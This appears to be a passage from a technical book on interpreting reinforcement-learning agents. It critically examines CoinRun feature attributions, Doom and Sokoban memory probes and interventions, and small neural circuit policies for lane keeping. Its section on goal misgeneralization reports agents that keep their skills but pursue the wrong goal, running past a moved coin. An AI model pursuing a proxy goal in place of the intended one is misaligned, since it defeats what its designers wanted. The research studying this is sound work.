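But the edited agent still avoided many buzzsaws. When buzzsaws were made invisible, the original network failed on 32.20% of levels because of them, so the edit produced only about 39% of the increase in failures that complete blindness to buzzsaws would cause. Hilton and colleagues repeated the procedure and reached about 50% at most before the agent's other abilities suffered. They conclude that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws, which is the redundancy problem described earlier. A separate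 factorisation of the activations gave them one feature for "buzzsaw obstacle" and another for "buzzsaw obstacle or platform", so it is plausible that the same layer detects buzzsaws in more than one way.

The edit supports the buzzsaw feature's label and the claim that the feature affects the agent's behaviour. It doesn't confirm the explanation of any particular frame, including the one with the hidden buzzsaw. Hilton and colleagues also didn't edit the coin feature, which later turned out to need testing most.

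### Wrong signs and strange frames

Coins usually raised the value estimate and enemies usually lowered it, but there were exceptions. In one frame, the buzzsaw feature had a positive attribution at one position and a negative one right next to it. Hilton and colleagues' best guess is that this happens because some things regularly appear together. Coins and long walls, for example, both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could learn to add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or to add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both work equally well in ordinary levels, but in the second case the display would show the wall lowering the value estimate.

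Attribution was even less reliable on frames where the network's outputs were extreme. In the frame with the false buzzsaw, most features had both large positive and large negative attributions, and Hilton and colleagues had no good explanation for this. In such frames, a large share of the attribution also tended to fall outside the named features, in what the display shows as a separate "residual". The factorisation treats every frame equally, so a few unusual frames hardly influence which features it finds.

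An advantage search is designed to find these frames. The explanation based on the crouching figure may well be right, but it comes from a frame where the method was behaving strangely. It would be safer to redraw the figure in another colour and check whether the drop disappears.

### Varied levels and readable features

Hilton and colleagues found features with clear meanings only in networks trained on many different levels. When they trained an agent on a fixed set of 100 levels, its value estimate rose smoothly throughout each episode, as if the network had memorised how many steps remained, and its features highlighted irrelevant background objects.

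This led to their diversity hypothesis, which is that a network usually develops readable features for objects if the objects vary enough during training, and does not develop them otherwise. The hypothesis also covers simpler visual patterns and the rules of the game. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects but has simple rules and few visual patterns. Consistent with the hypothesis, the readable features in the third layer were about objects, and features in earlier and later layers were much harder to interpret.

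To test the idea, they chose seven different numbers of training levels and trained two networks for each. Two researchers then judged how often each network's eight features focused consistently on the same objects and had sensible attributions. The table shows the average results for each number of levels.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged readable | Range of the four ratings |
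|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% | 3.8–52.5% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% | 6.3–22.5% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% | 10.0–21.3% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% | 23.8–45.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% | 53.8–90.0% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% | 75.0–90.0% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% | 70.0–96.3% |

The overall trend is clear, but the ratings are rough. For one network trained on 100 levels, one of the two researchers judged 52.5% of the features readable and the other judged 8.75% readable. Hilton and colleagues hid the number of levels from the raters, who could still partly guess it from how smooth the value curves were. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which introduces bias. They call the results "primarily illustrative" and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

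Variety and performance on new levels also rose together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Hilton and colleagues tried to add visual variety by retraining the network with randomly generated drawings of the game's objects. They hoped that images optimised to excite a unit would become recognisable, but in the intermediate layers these images remained featureless clouds of colour. The researchers suggest that variety may matter only if the task requires the network to deal with it.

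*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) tests a related idea with a less subjective measure. It describes training small language models on data that varied in four ways, including the number of examples (from 200 to 200,000) and vocabulary size, and using interventions to measure whether a particular internal mechanism had formed. It concludes that diversity drives the emergence of such mechanisms. This supports a connection between varied data and internal structure, but a viewer may not be able to recognise in an overlay a mechanism that researchers can detect by intervention.

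### Running right, past the coin

In ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so an agent that seeks coins and an agent that simply runs right would both do well. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) separated the two by training agents on these levels and then moving the coin to random places. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

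Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills in the new setting but pursues the wrong goal. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicates the failure and reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level in training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

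Success rates alone can hide the failure, because an agent running right will often hit the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper about repairing the problem, a standard trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the small difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The coin had a positive attribution in the display. But in an earlier account of their project, Langosco's team report that the network Hilton and colleagues had published also ignored coins that had been moved, unless it ran into one by accident. When they applied the same display to levels with moved coins, the coin generally no longer had a positive attribution, and no single feature picked out coins regardless of their surroundings.

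A commenter on that account pointed out several complications. The network had trained on the original version of CoinRun, but the altered levels came from a later version without the speed squares, so the images were unfamiliar in more than one way. The team had also recalculated the features from the altered levels, so the original coin feature might still have contributed to the value estimate, but too weakly for the factorisation to select it. A weaker contribution could mean either that the feature responded less to a moved coin or that the value estimate depended less on the feature.

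The value estimate gives clearer evidence. Langosco and colleagues compared it across 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. For their own agent, the estimate was much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. When they made the end wall permeable, the estimate peaked when the figure was just left of the wall, but the agent continued through the wall in all 114 cases where it reached it. The value estimate had apparently come to depend on the wall, while the policy had come to favor moving right.

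As in Breakout, an attribution to the value estimate can't show what the policy is aiming for. The coin and the wall always appear together in ordinary levels, so the coin could have a positive attribution even if the value estimate tracks the end of the level. The activations at the coin's position may have responded partly to the wall, since their receptive fields are large enough to include it. The false coin in the background was also next to a wall, which is consistent with this but is only one example.

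The original attribution still describes how the activations contributed to the value estimate in levels where the coin was in its usual place. But it doesn't show that the agent wanted the coin, or that the coin would keep its influence if moved.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, go further and suggest that a CoinRun agent's internal state may not represent the coin at all. They trained helper networks to decide when the agent should hand control to an expert. A helper given the game image handed over control on 11.4% of steps with a coin in view and never without one. A helper given the activations of the agent's penultimate layer handed over control on 6.1% of steps with a coin and 13.4% without, and it mostly did so near ledges.

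This is indirect evidence, because the second helper may have had information about the coin without using it. It also concerns a different agent and a much later layer. A network could detect coins in its third layer and discard that information before the last layers, so the finding is consistent with Hilton and colleagues' coin feature.

Training a network on the reward directly doesn't necessarily help. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, studied networks trained to predict CoinRun's reward, which comes only from the coin. The networks had low error on ordinary test data but badly mispredicted the reward in altered scenes, and they did not adequately represent the relevant features. His tools revealed these failures but did not clearly show what the networks computed instead.

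The edit that worked for buzzsaws could help show what the coin feature did. A researcher would remove the coin feature and run the agent on ordinary levels and on levels with moved coins. If removing it didn't change the agent's route on either kind of level, that would be good evidence that the feature contributed to the value estimate without guiding the policy, although a second coin detector elsewhere in the network could produce the same result.

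## Agents with memory: a Doom player and a Sokoban player

The CoinRun agent had no memory, so its action at each step depended only on the image at that step. When an agent has a hidden state, the event that explains an action may have happened hundreds of frames earlier.

Suppose an agent has to collect a health pack before a blue sphere, and dies if it touches the sphere first. At step 200, the sphere is straight ahead. An agent that collected the pack at step 80 should run to the sphere, and one that hasn't should turn away. The image can be the same in both cases, with only the agent's hidden state differing. No saliency map of frame 200 can highlight the health pack, because the pack isn't in that frame.

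A researcher can check for a delayed cause by running step 200 of one episode with the hidden state from the other episode, provided the log kept the state from before each update. If the agent then takes the other episode's action, the cause came before step 200. Replaying the earlier observations and altering a few at a time can then show which ones mattered, although the altered stretch has to cover the whole event.

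### A memory drawn as a heat map

*DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) describes a viewer for an agent that plays in ViZDoom, a simulator based on the video game Doom. The agent has to collect a green armour, a red armour, a health pack and a soul-sphere, in that order. The items and walls are placed at random. The agent earns 0.5 points for each correct item, but loses 0.25 for a wrong one, which also ends the episode. Otherwise the episode times out after 525 steps. The agent sees only a 90-degree view ahead, so it needs some record of what it has already collected.

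That record is a hidden state of 128 elements, each between −1 and 1. The viewer draws it as a heat map with one row per element and one column per step, showing negative values in blue, positive values in orange and values near zero in grey. A full-length episode fills 67,200 cells. When the user moves a marker along the heat map, the video, a map of the agent's path and a chart of the action probabilities move to the same step. The viewer also shows timelines from the simulator's records, such as whether an item is in view, and the user can drag one over the heat map to compare it with a row.

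One timeline, which shows how undecided the agent is, is easy to misread. Its values are 1 minus the variance of the action probabilities, on a stated scale from 0 to 1. But with five actions, the variance is only 0.16 even when the agent is completely certain, so the value can't fall below 0.84 unless the display rescales it.

The rows have no natural order, so the user can sort them by total activation, by most change, or by least change. Jaunet and colleagues justify looking at the size of activations by arguing that modern training methods, such as weight decay, make an unused feature very unlikely to be highly active. This seems doubtful. Weight decay keeps weights small, but an element can hold a large value while the weights leading from it to the action are close to zero.

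### An element that seemed to record armour

Three specialists tried the viewer. One began with a two-dimensional map that places steps with similar memory close together. He selected a cluster that ran from the start of an episode until the green armour came into view, then sorted the rows by stability. One element was blue until the green armour appeared and orange for the rest of the episode, so he took it to be a flag for "green armour seen".

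Other episodes didn't fit this reading. In one, the element started grey. When he replayed that episode, he found that it began with no armour in view, whereas the first had begun with the red armour in view. In another, the green armour was visible from the first step, and the element stayed orange throughout. He concluded that the element recorded whether the agent had seen any armour. He added that it also recorded whether the agent had collected the green armour, because it stayed orange after the agent did so, even with the red armour in view.

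Checking more episodes showed that the first label was too simple, but the final label is a compromise fitted to a handful of episodes. An element that meant "no need to look for the green armour any more" might have much the same trace. To test whether the element affects behaviour, a researcher could wait until the agent has collected the green armour, set the element back to its blue value, and check whether the agent starts searching again. Jaunet and colleagues did not run this test, and they say that researchers can use the viewer to form hypotheses but not to confirm or reject them.

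Another specialist found two elements that he described as flags for having collected the health pack. But they became active four steps before the agent reached it, so they may instead have responded to the pack being close.

He also noticed that the agent turned right for almost 15 steps to get out of a dead end, and later went back into it. He concluded that the dead end was not in its memory. That doesn't follow, because the hidden state could have contained information about the dead end without that information affecting the agent's route.

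### Removing half the memory

Jaunet and colleagues did run one intervention, on a different agent. That agent had 512 memory elements and an easier task, surviving by collecting health packs. They kept the 256 elements with the highest total activation and set the others to zero. The table shows averages over 100 episodes.

| | Full memory | Half memory |
|---|---|---|
| Steps survived | 503.98 | 493.92 |
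| Health packs collected | 37.56 | 37.88 |
| Poison collected | 4.28 | 4.66 |
| Health | 81.47 | 81.61 |

They suggest that at least 256 elements are not essential. The agent clearly managed without them, but they removed the elements already closest to zero, which changed the hidden state about as little as removing half of it could. Without a comparison with removing a random half, or the most active half, the result doesn't show that high activation identifies the elements the agent needs.

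The evaluation of the viewer has similar limits. Each specialist watched a ten-minute demonstration, explored recorded episodes for 35 minutes, and then answered questions. All three found the two-dimensional map the most useful view and thought the tool for zooming in on rows was unintuitive. One of them had designed the agent and the task and was the main collaborator on the viewer. Nobody knew the correct label for any element, so the study shows that specialists can interpret a memory within an hour, but not how often their interpretations are right.

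*DynamicsExplorer* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2020) lets users check a pattern across many episodes instead of relying on a few. Its agent tilts a circular maze to roll a ball to the centre, and its hidden state has 256 channels. The viewer shows these as a heat map beside the ball's path, for many simulated runs with different amounts of friction. A user who notices a pattern in some channels can search all the runs for it and see whether the ball moved in the same way each time. The user can also search for a movement of the ball and compare the channels. This kind of search would probably have exposed the first armour label sooner. However, a channel that merely follows the ball would match every time, whether or not the agent used it.

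### Reading a plan from each square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, worked in the opposite order, first deciding what the agent's memory might contain, then looking for it and trying to change it. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it has to push four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. It can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable.

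This agent's hidden state lets it continue a calculation from one step to the next. It doesn't need memory to know where things are, because it sees the whole board at every step. The network uses a design called DRC, which Guez and others introduced in 2019, and has three recurrent layers. Each layer is an 8-by-8 grid with 32 channels, so every square of the board has its own 32 activations in each layer. The network updates all three layers three times before each move, and each update is called a tick.

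Nobody gave the agent a model of the game or a search procedure, but after training it solved 97.3% of unseen levels. It also solved more of the harder levels when the researchers made it stand still for a few steps first. This suggests it uses the extra steps to plan, but a good score can't show whether there is a plan or what it is.

Bush and colleagues looked for two properties of each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each property has five possible labels (up, down, left, right and never), which the researchers could assign only after the episode had ended.

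Their probe gives each label $k$ a score $l_k = w_k^{\top} g$, where $g$ is the list of 32 activations at one square and $w_k$ is a list of 32 learned weights. With five labels, the probe has only 160 parameters. They trained it on 3,000 episodes and tested it on 1,000 others. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw board.

Accuracy would be misleading here because the right label for most squares is "never". The table instead shows F1 scores averaged over the five labels. A probe's F1 score for a label is high only if the probe finds most cases of that label and is usually right when it predicts it. For box pushes, the single-square baseline had an F1 score of 0.96 on "never" but zero on up, down and left.

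| Probe input | Agent's moves | Box pushes |
|---|---|---|
| One square of the raw board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| One square, layer 1 / 2 / 3 | 0.80 / 0.86 / 0.85 | 0.87 / 0.93 / 0.87 |
| 3 by 3 squares of the raw board | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| 3 by 3 squares, layer 1 / 2 / 3 | 0.88 / 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.94 / 0.95 / 0.94 |

The single-square baseline is very weak, because one square of the raw board shows only whether it contains a wall, a box, a target or the agent. The 3-by-3 baseline is fairer, but even the activations at a single square do much better than it, so the network must have brought information from elsewhere on the board to that square.

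Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores a list of actions, such as "left, left, up". Probes for the action one to ten steps ahead did only slightly better than the baseline, even though each received a whole layer of activations. They treat this as ruling out the idea. It shows that their method can produce a negative result, but the network could still store such a list in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

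### Plans that change between ticks

Drawing the probe's predictions on the board as arrows comes much closer to an explanation than a heat map of 128 unnamed rows does. The arrows usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. Some are wrong, particularly those for the agent's own moves, but later steps usually correct them.

In one level, the arrows after the first tick show a box going down a corridor to the nearest target. This route can't work because the box would block the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Over the next few ticks, the arrows change to show a longer route. In another level, the arrows first show two boxes going to the same target, then show one of the boxes going to a different target. Someone who saved only the last tick of each step would miss most of these changes.

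Bush and colleagues designed these levels by hand to make the plans easy to see, so the examples don't show how often such corrections happen. For a broader test, they made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes and decoded its plan after each of the 15 ticks. The decoded plans became steadily better predictions of what the agent later did.

They also built levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that has another box at its far end. The agent solved at least half of these levels without waiting when the corridors were two squares long, but needed three steps of waiting to do so when they were 14 squares long. In the decoded plans, the path grew backwards from the far end, and the first move changed once the path reached the entrance. This fits a search that extends the path a little at each tick.

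*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applies the same kind of probe to other Sokoban networks. A network with four layers of computation per step initially had a more complete plan than one with two, but the smaller network caught up over the next few steps. The two networks solved almost the same share of levels. A plan decoded from a single early frame can therefore make the smaller network look worse than it is.

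### Writing a different plan into the memory

To find out whether the agent follows the decoded plan, Bush and colleagues changed it. They added the probe's weights for a label to the activations at the square they wanted to relabel:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

The Sokoban experiment used 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push a box to a target by a short or a long route. The agent normally took the shorter one. The intervention added a vector for "never" to the agent's activations along the short route, and a vector for a direction of movement at the start of the long one. It counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, the experiment also tested random vectors of similar size.

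| Layer changed | Agent's path: probe | Agent's path: random | Box route: probe | Box route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the probe's directions affect behaviour over many steps, especially in the third layer. The comparison with random probes was necessary because, for the agent's path, their success rates varied so much that at least one of the five must have succeeded more than half the time. Perhaps almost any large disturbance on the short path can make the agent avoid it, which leaves only the long path.

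Most of the effect on the agent's path also seems to come from blocking the short path. When the researchers left out the "never" labels and added only directions, success fell much more for the agent's path than for box routes. The box results are therefore better evidence that researchers can write a new route into the agent's memory, although the success rates for boxes are lower.

The decoded plan changed too, but part of that change is automatic, because adding $w_k$ to the activations raises the probe's score for label $k$ by $\lVert w_k \rVert^2$ whether or not the network uses that direction. Only new arrows on unedited squares can show that the network has revised its plan. In the published examples, the arrows extended along the longer route.

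The Doom study did not test any of its readings this way, so its armour element is still a candidate that someone found by eye. The Sokoban study supports a claim about what the agent does when its decoded plan changes. However, the Doom study's heat map lets a user notice something nobody thought to look for. The probes could find only the properties that Bush and colleagues had defined in advance, which were easier to guess in Sokoban because each square of the board matches one position in the hidden state.

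### From probes to individual channels

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a separately trained network of the same design, which receives colour images of 10-by-10 boards. They could read much of the plan without a probe. A "box right" channel, for example, is highly active at squares from which the agent will later push a box to the right. They labelled 59 of the 96 channels as path channels, which hold parts of the plan for the agent or the boxes.

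They then erased only what a group of channels had carried over from earlier steps, and let the network recompute those channels from a recent observation. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6% when they did this to the 59 path channels and by 10.5% when they did it to the other 37. To compare groups of equal size, they also tried a random 37 of the path channels, and the share fell by 41.3%. The test of the halved Doom memory needed a comparison like this. Erasing only the carried-over information also directly tests delayed causes, because the channels could still respond to the recent observation.

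Some channels become active long before the move they predict. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel represents the second push while a short-term channel represents the first. After the first push, the representation of the second moves to its own short-term channel. A viewer comparing the long-term activation with the current frame might mistake it for an error, because the agent is about to push a box across that square in a different direction.

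The weights between the path channels show how the network builds its plans. Some weights extend a path one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. At obstacles, the channels take negative values, which spread back along the path and erase its last squares so that another route can replace it. When the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the agent solved a level of 40 by 40 squares, far larger than any in its training. They found similar channels and weights in four other trained networks. They couldn't label 21 of the channels in the main network.

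### Why a probe can read what the agent ignores

A researcher trains a probe to predict a label from the agent's memory, without using the weights that lead from the memory to the agent's action. Suppose a memory has two elements, $a$ and $b$, and the agent turns left whenever $2a + 0b$ is above 1. If $b$ perfectly records whether the agent has seen the red armour, a probe will read this from $b$ without error, even though changing $b$ never affects whether the agent turns left.

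A network may carry such information for several reasons. In the Sokoban agent, the policy and the value estimate share their last layer of activations, so a property may be there only because it helps predict reward. Convolutional layers may also pass on image details that later layers do not use. Other information has an effect only in certain situations, so a test at any other moment will find none.

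The probe may also compute the plan itself, in which case the plan it outputs may not be in the network. This is more likely with larger probes, which is one reason to prefer a probe with 160 parameters. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) takes a different precaution when decoding language models' routes through a grid. Its probe predicts all the steps at once, so it can't use its prediction for one step to compute the next.

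Taufeeque and colleagues give an example of information that matters only some of the time. They measured how often they could change the agent's next action by editing its activations, across 10,000 moves. They succeeded in 82.5% of cases using a box probe, but in only 20.7% using a probe for the agent's own moves. Editing the agent-movement channels directly raised this to 53.2%. They say the score for these channels is low because the agent's planned path matters only when it isn't pushing a box, and their test included moves on which it was. Bush and colleagues redirected the agent's path in levels where it was walking without a box, which may be why their success rates were so much higher.

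The highest scores, 98.9% and 99.7%, came from channels that hold the agent's immediate next action. These scores are the least informative about planning, because changing a nearly finished decision changes the action.

In another set of 200 levels, Bush and colleagues tried to help the agent instead of misleading it. When the agent acted without waiting, it failed all of them because it pushed a box onto a target at the entrance to a corridor and blocked the way to another box. Adding one correct arrow to its memory could let it solve these levels, but the effect depended on the arrow and the layer. In the second layer, an arrow for the agent's path into the corridor worked very well, while an arrow for pushing the box out of the way did no better than a random direction.

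The single-square probe also read box pushes most accurately at the second layer, with a score of 0.93. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network checks for conflicts between its plans at this layer or just after it. Box arrows in the same layer had worked in 72.7% of the levels with a short and a long route, so the network can use this information. It apparently didn't do so when deciding whether to block the corridor.

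## Lane keeping with 19 control neurons

The study of the Sokoban network's path channels left 21 of its 96 channels unlabeled. Another approach is to build a network small enough for a researcher to look at every unit. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) did this to keep a car in its lane in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*. A convolutional front end turns each camera image into 32 numerical features. A controller with 19 units, which they call neurons, turns these features into a steering command through 253 connections, or synapses.

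### A circuit modelled on a worm

The design, called a neural circuit policy (NCP), takes its layout from the nervous system of the soil worm *C. elegans*. In *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed to Learn Simple Robotic Control?* (2018), Hasani, Lechner and colleagues had already given a model of one of the worm's circuits new parameters so that it controlled simulated and real robots.

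In the driving network, the 32 features feed 12 interneurons, which feed six command neurons, which feed one motor neuron. The motor neuron's output is the steering command. The command neurons also connect to each other, so they can pass information from one moment to the next. This layout allows 498 connections, and the network uses about half of them.

Each neuron has a value that changes continuously. Farsang, Lechner and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses Does it Make a Difference?*, write the equation for neuron $i$ as

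$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = g_i\,(e_i - x_i) + \sum_j g_{ji}\,\sigma(a_{ji} y_j + b_{ji})\,(e_{ji} - x_i).$$

The first term is a leak, which pulls the neuron's value $x_i$ back to a resting value $e_i$ with strength $g_i$. Each synapse also pulls $x_i$ towards its own target value, $e_{ji}$. The sending neuron or feature $y_j$ controls how hard the synapse pulls through $\sigma$, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The other letters are constants that the network learns.

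Suppose, with invented numbers, that the resting value is 0, the leak has strength 1, and there is one synapse with a target of 1 and a maximum strength of 4. While the sender is silent, the neuron drifts back towards 0 and covers about 63% of the distance in one second. If the sender then opens the synapse to 75% of its maximum strength, the equation becomes $dx/dt = 3 - 4x$. The neuron now settles at 0.75 and covers about 63% of the distance in a quarter of a second. The input has changed both the value the neuron settles at and how fast it gets there, which is why this type of neuron is called a liquid time-constant neuron.

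This makes the traces harder to read. A neuron's activation lags behind the image, and the lag varies during the drive. A synapse's effect can also depend on the state of the receiving neuron. A synapse with a target of 0.5 would raise a neuron at 0.2, lower one at 0.8, and have no effect on one at 0.5, however active the sending neuron was. You therefore can't always tell from a wiring diagram alone whether a connection mattered at a given moment.

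### Recorded roads and a real car

Lechner and colleagues ran two kinds of test. In the passive test, the networks predicted a human driver's steering on recordings from public roads. In the active test, the networks steered a real car around a private track, which was narrower than a public road and had no lane markings. No network trained on the public roads drove well there, so the researchers recorded a person driving the track and trained a separate set of networks on that data. The simulator results in this section all come from later studies.

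The comparison networks were a purely convolutional network and two recurrent networks with 64 units each, the widely used LSTM and the older, continuous-time CT-RNN. According to the technology news site Synced (2020), the NCP's errors in predicting steering were comparable to theirs. The LSTM did best in the passive test, but Lechner and colleagues report that it failed to drive properly in the active test when they added random noise to the camera images. As with the GTA V drivers described earlier, scores on recordings were a poor predictor of driving performance.

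Synced also reports that the complete NCP network is 63 times smaller than the convolutional one, and that its controller is 970 times sparser than the LSTM and 241 times sparser than the CT-RNN. The last two figures are hard to reproduce. If the CT-RNN's 64 units each receive the 32 features and each other's outputs, it has 64 × 96 = 6,144 connections, or 24 times as many as the NCP. An LSTM has four such sets, or 97 times as many as the NCP. Both published ratios are almost exactly ten times as large, so either they are based on another measure of sparsity or a decimal point is misplaced.

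### Activity drawn along the route

The researchers saved the camera images and the car's GPS positions during the real drives, then ran the networks over the images again to recover the internal states, much as the chapter on logging recommends. The neurons' values depend on elapsed time, so the replay must use the same interval between images as the original drive.

They drew each neuron's output as a colour along a map of the track. A second set of maps shows each neuron's time constant, meaning how quickly it was responding at each point. For lane keeping, these maps are probably better than a video, because a neuron that responds to left-hand bends should have the same colour at every left-hand bend, and a viewer can see any exceptions at a glance.

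The researchers tested the networks on the same track that appears in the training recordings, which limits what the maps can show. A neuron that changes colour at one bend might be responding to the bend, or to a tree or building that always appears there. Driving the track in the opposite direction would help separate these possibilities, since every left-hand bend would become a right-hand one with a different background.

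Lechner and colleagues also plotted 13 neurons of the NCP and all 64 units of the LSTM individually against the steering output, using colour to show the steering angle. They present these plots as evidence that the NCP's internal activity is more concise than the LSTM's. If the points for a neuron lie along a narrow curve, a viewer can read the steering from that neuron alone.

A close match with steering is expected because the command neurons are one step away from the output and the network only steers. While the car stays in its lane, the curvature of the road, the position of its edge in the image and the steering angle also change together. Neurons that respond to any of these would produce similar plots, so the plots can't show which one a neuron responds to (the earlier problem of correlation without cause).

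### The role of every single cell

When the study came out, Ramin Hasani, who led it with Mathias Lechner, said in AIhub's *new sparse rnn architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020) that "the role of every single cell at any driving decision can be identified". He added that this is impossible for larger deep learning models.

Some roles follow from the wiring. The motor neuron produces the steering command, and all the network's information about the road must pass through the six command neurons to reach it. Those six are also the main place where the controller can store information, because they connect to one another, although every neuron keeps a fading trace of its own past. These roles are certain, but they would be the same before training, and they apply to whole layers, so they don't distinguish one command neuron from another.

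The 2020 study distinguishes individual neurons by their activity, shown on route maps and in steering plots, which is correlational evidence. The noise test did intervene, but on the camera images, and it measured how well the whole network performed. To identify a neuron's role in a particular decision, a researcher would have to change that neuron at that moment and see how the steering changes. This is quick to do in a controller with only 19 neurons.

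The convolutional front end leaves a bigger gap in the explanation. Its 32 features have no names, and a neuron's role is only as clear as its inputs. Suppose an interneuron responds mainly to feature 17, which is high wherever a dark strip meets a light one. That feature may stand for the road edge on one stretch and for a shadow on another. Someone could understand how all 19 neurons respond to their inputs and still not know why the car steered towards the shadow.

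Hasani (2020) also makes a broader claim in his dissertation, *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments*, where he describes liquid time-constant networks as a dynamic causal model that can learn causal relationships from training data. In MIT's *These neural networks know what they're doing*, he said that such systems reason causally, so "we can know and point out how they function". The equation describes how inputs change the neurons and how the neurons change the output, but so do the equations of any network whose weights are known. Its form doesn't prevent a network trained to copy a human driver from learning a cue that merely accompanies the driver's steering, like the dashboard light in the earlier example.

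### Decision trees for single neurons

Hasani also co-authored a later, more cautious paper, *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023). It argues that a small number of neurons isn't enough to make a network readable, because several neurons may contribute to one behaviour and one neuron may contribute to several. It calls the direct approach of watching a neuron's response next to the agent's inputs "extremely inefficient and tedious".

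Instead, Wang and colleagues fit a decision tree to each neuron. The simulator records the car's speed, heading, road curvature, distance from the lane centre, position along the lane, and heading error (the angle between the car and the lane). The tree predicts the neuron's response from these variables using up to three yes-or-no tests, such as whether the car is more than some distance to the right of the centre. Each route through the tree is a short list of conditions under which the neuron has about the same response, and they treat each route as a strategy. A second tree predicts the strategy from the neuron's response alone, for use when the true state of the road is unknown.

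They then score how cleanly the neurons match the strategies. The first score is the variance of a neuron's response within one strategy, after scaling by the neuron's range, and lower values are better.

The second is the mutual information gap. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. Leaving out a correction for strategies that overlap, the gap is

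$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(z^{\text{best}};P_k) - I(z^{\text{second}};P_k)}{H(P_k)},$$

where $P_k$ is one of $K$ strategies, $H(P_k)$ is the uncertainty about whether the car is in it, and the two $I$ terms are the mutual information of the most and second most informative neurons. For example, if the uncertainty is 0.9 bits and the two neurons provide 0.6 and 0.25 bits, the gap for that strategy is 0.35/0.9, or 0.39. A large gap means that one neuron stands out as the neuron for that strategy.

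The third score, modularity, measures how much each neuron specializes in a single strategy. It is close to 1 if the neuron has high mutual information with one strategy and little with the others.

The driving test used VISTA, a simulator that builds new camera views from recordings of real drives. This NCP had 20 interneurons, eight command neurons and two motor neurons for steering and speed, which made it larger than the 2020 one. Wang and colleagues compared it with five other networks of similar size. In the table, GRU is another common recurrent network, and ODE-RNN and CfC are continuous-time designs.

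| Network | Variance (lower is better) | Information gap (higher is better) | Modularity (higher is better) | Route covered without a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCP | 0.0068 | 0.390 | 0.977 | 100% |
| LSTM | 0.0172 | 0.195 | 0.985 | 100% |
| GRU | 0.0158 | 0.161 | 0.980 | 92% |
| ODE-RNN | 0.0151 | 0.159 | 0.977 | 42% |
| CfC | 0.0191 | 0.139 | 0.968 | 99% |
| Fully connected, no memory | 0.0124 | 0.135 | 0.970 | 100% |

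The NCP has twice the information gap of the next best network. It is uncertain how well this lead would hold up in other training runs, because Wang and colleagues give no spread for the driving scores. For two simpler tasks, a pendulum and a running robot, they averaged five runs and gave the spread.

It is also unclear how well the scores measure what a person could understand. Wang and colleagues compared them with the size of the decision trees, because earlier research had found that people spend longer on larger explanations. In driving, the information gap had rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.77 with different measures of size. These fall short of the roughly 0.89 needed to pass the usual significance test with only six networks, and the scores and size measures come from the same trees.

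In the running robot task, 128 activations of a Decision Transformer, a much larger model, had slightly better variance and modularity than the NCP but a lower information gap. By two of the three scores, then, a large model looks as readable as a compact one.

The second tree did not do very well either. When it predicted the strategy from the NCP driving network's responses, only about 60% of the conditions it listed were true of the car at that moment. An overlay that showed these conditions as captions would often be wrong.

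The strongest evidence in the paper comes from removing the eight command neurons one at a time. After reading the trees, Wang and colleagues had suspected that some of these neurons hardly mattered, because neurons 3 and 4 mostly followed the car's speed and the tree for neuron 7 had no splits. The car still covered 97% to 100% of the route when neuron 3, 4 or 7 was removed, but only 3% to 29% when any one of the other five was removed.

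So the trees had correctly identified the neurons the car could do without. However, the score measures only how far the car gets, and this network also controls speed. Removing neuron 3 may have changed how fast the car drove without making it crash.

Removing each of the other five neurons shows that the car needs it, but not what it does. One neuron in the driving network responds in finer detail when the car is to the right of the lane centre. If that is its role, removing it should cause failures mainly on that side. The CoinRun researchers counted failures by cause in this way, which made their label for the buzzsaw feature much more convincing.

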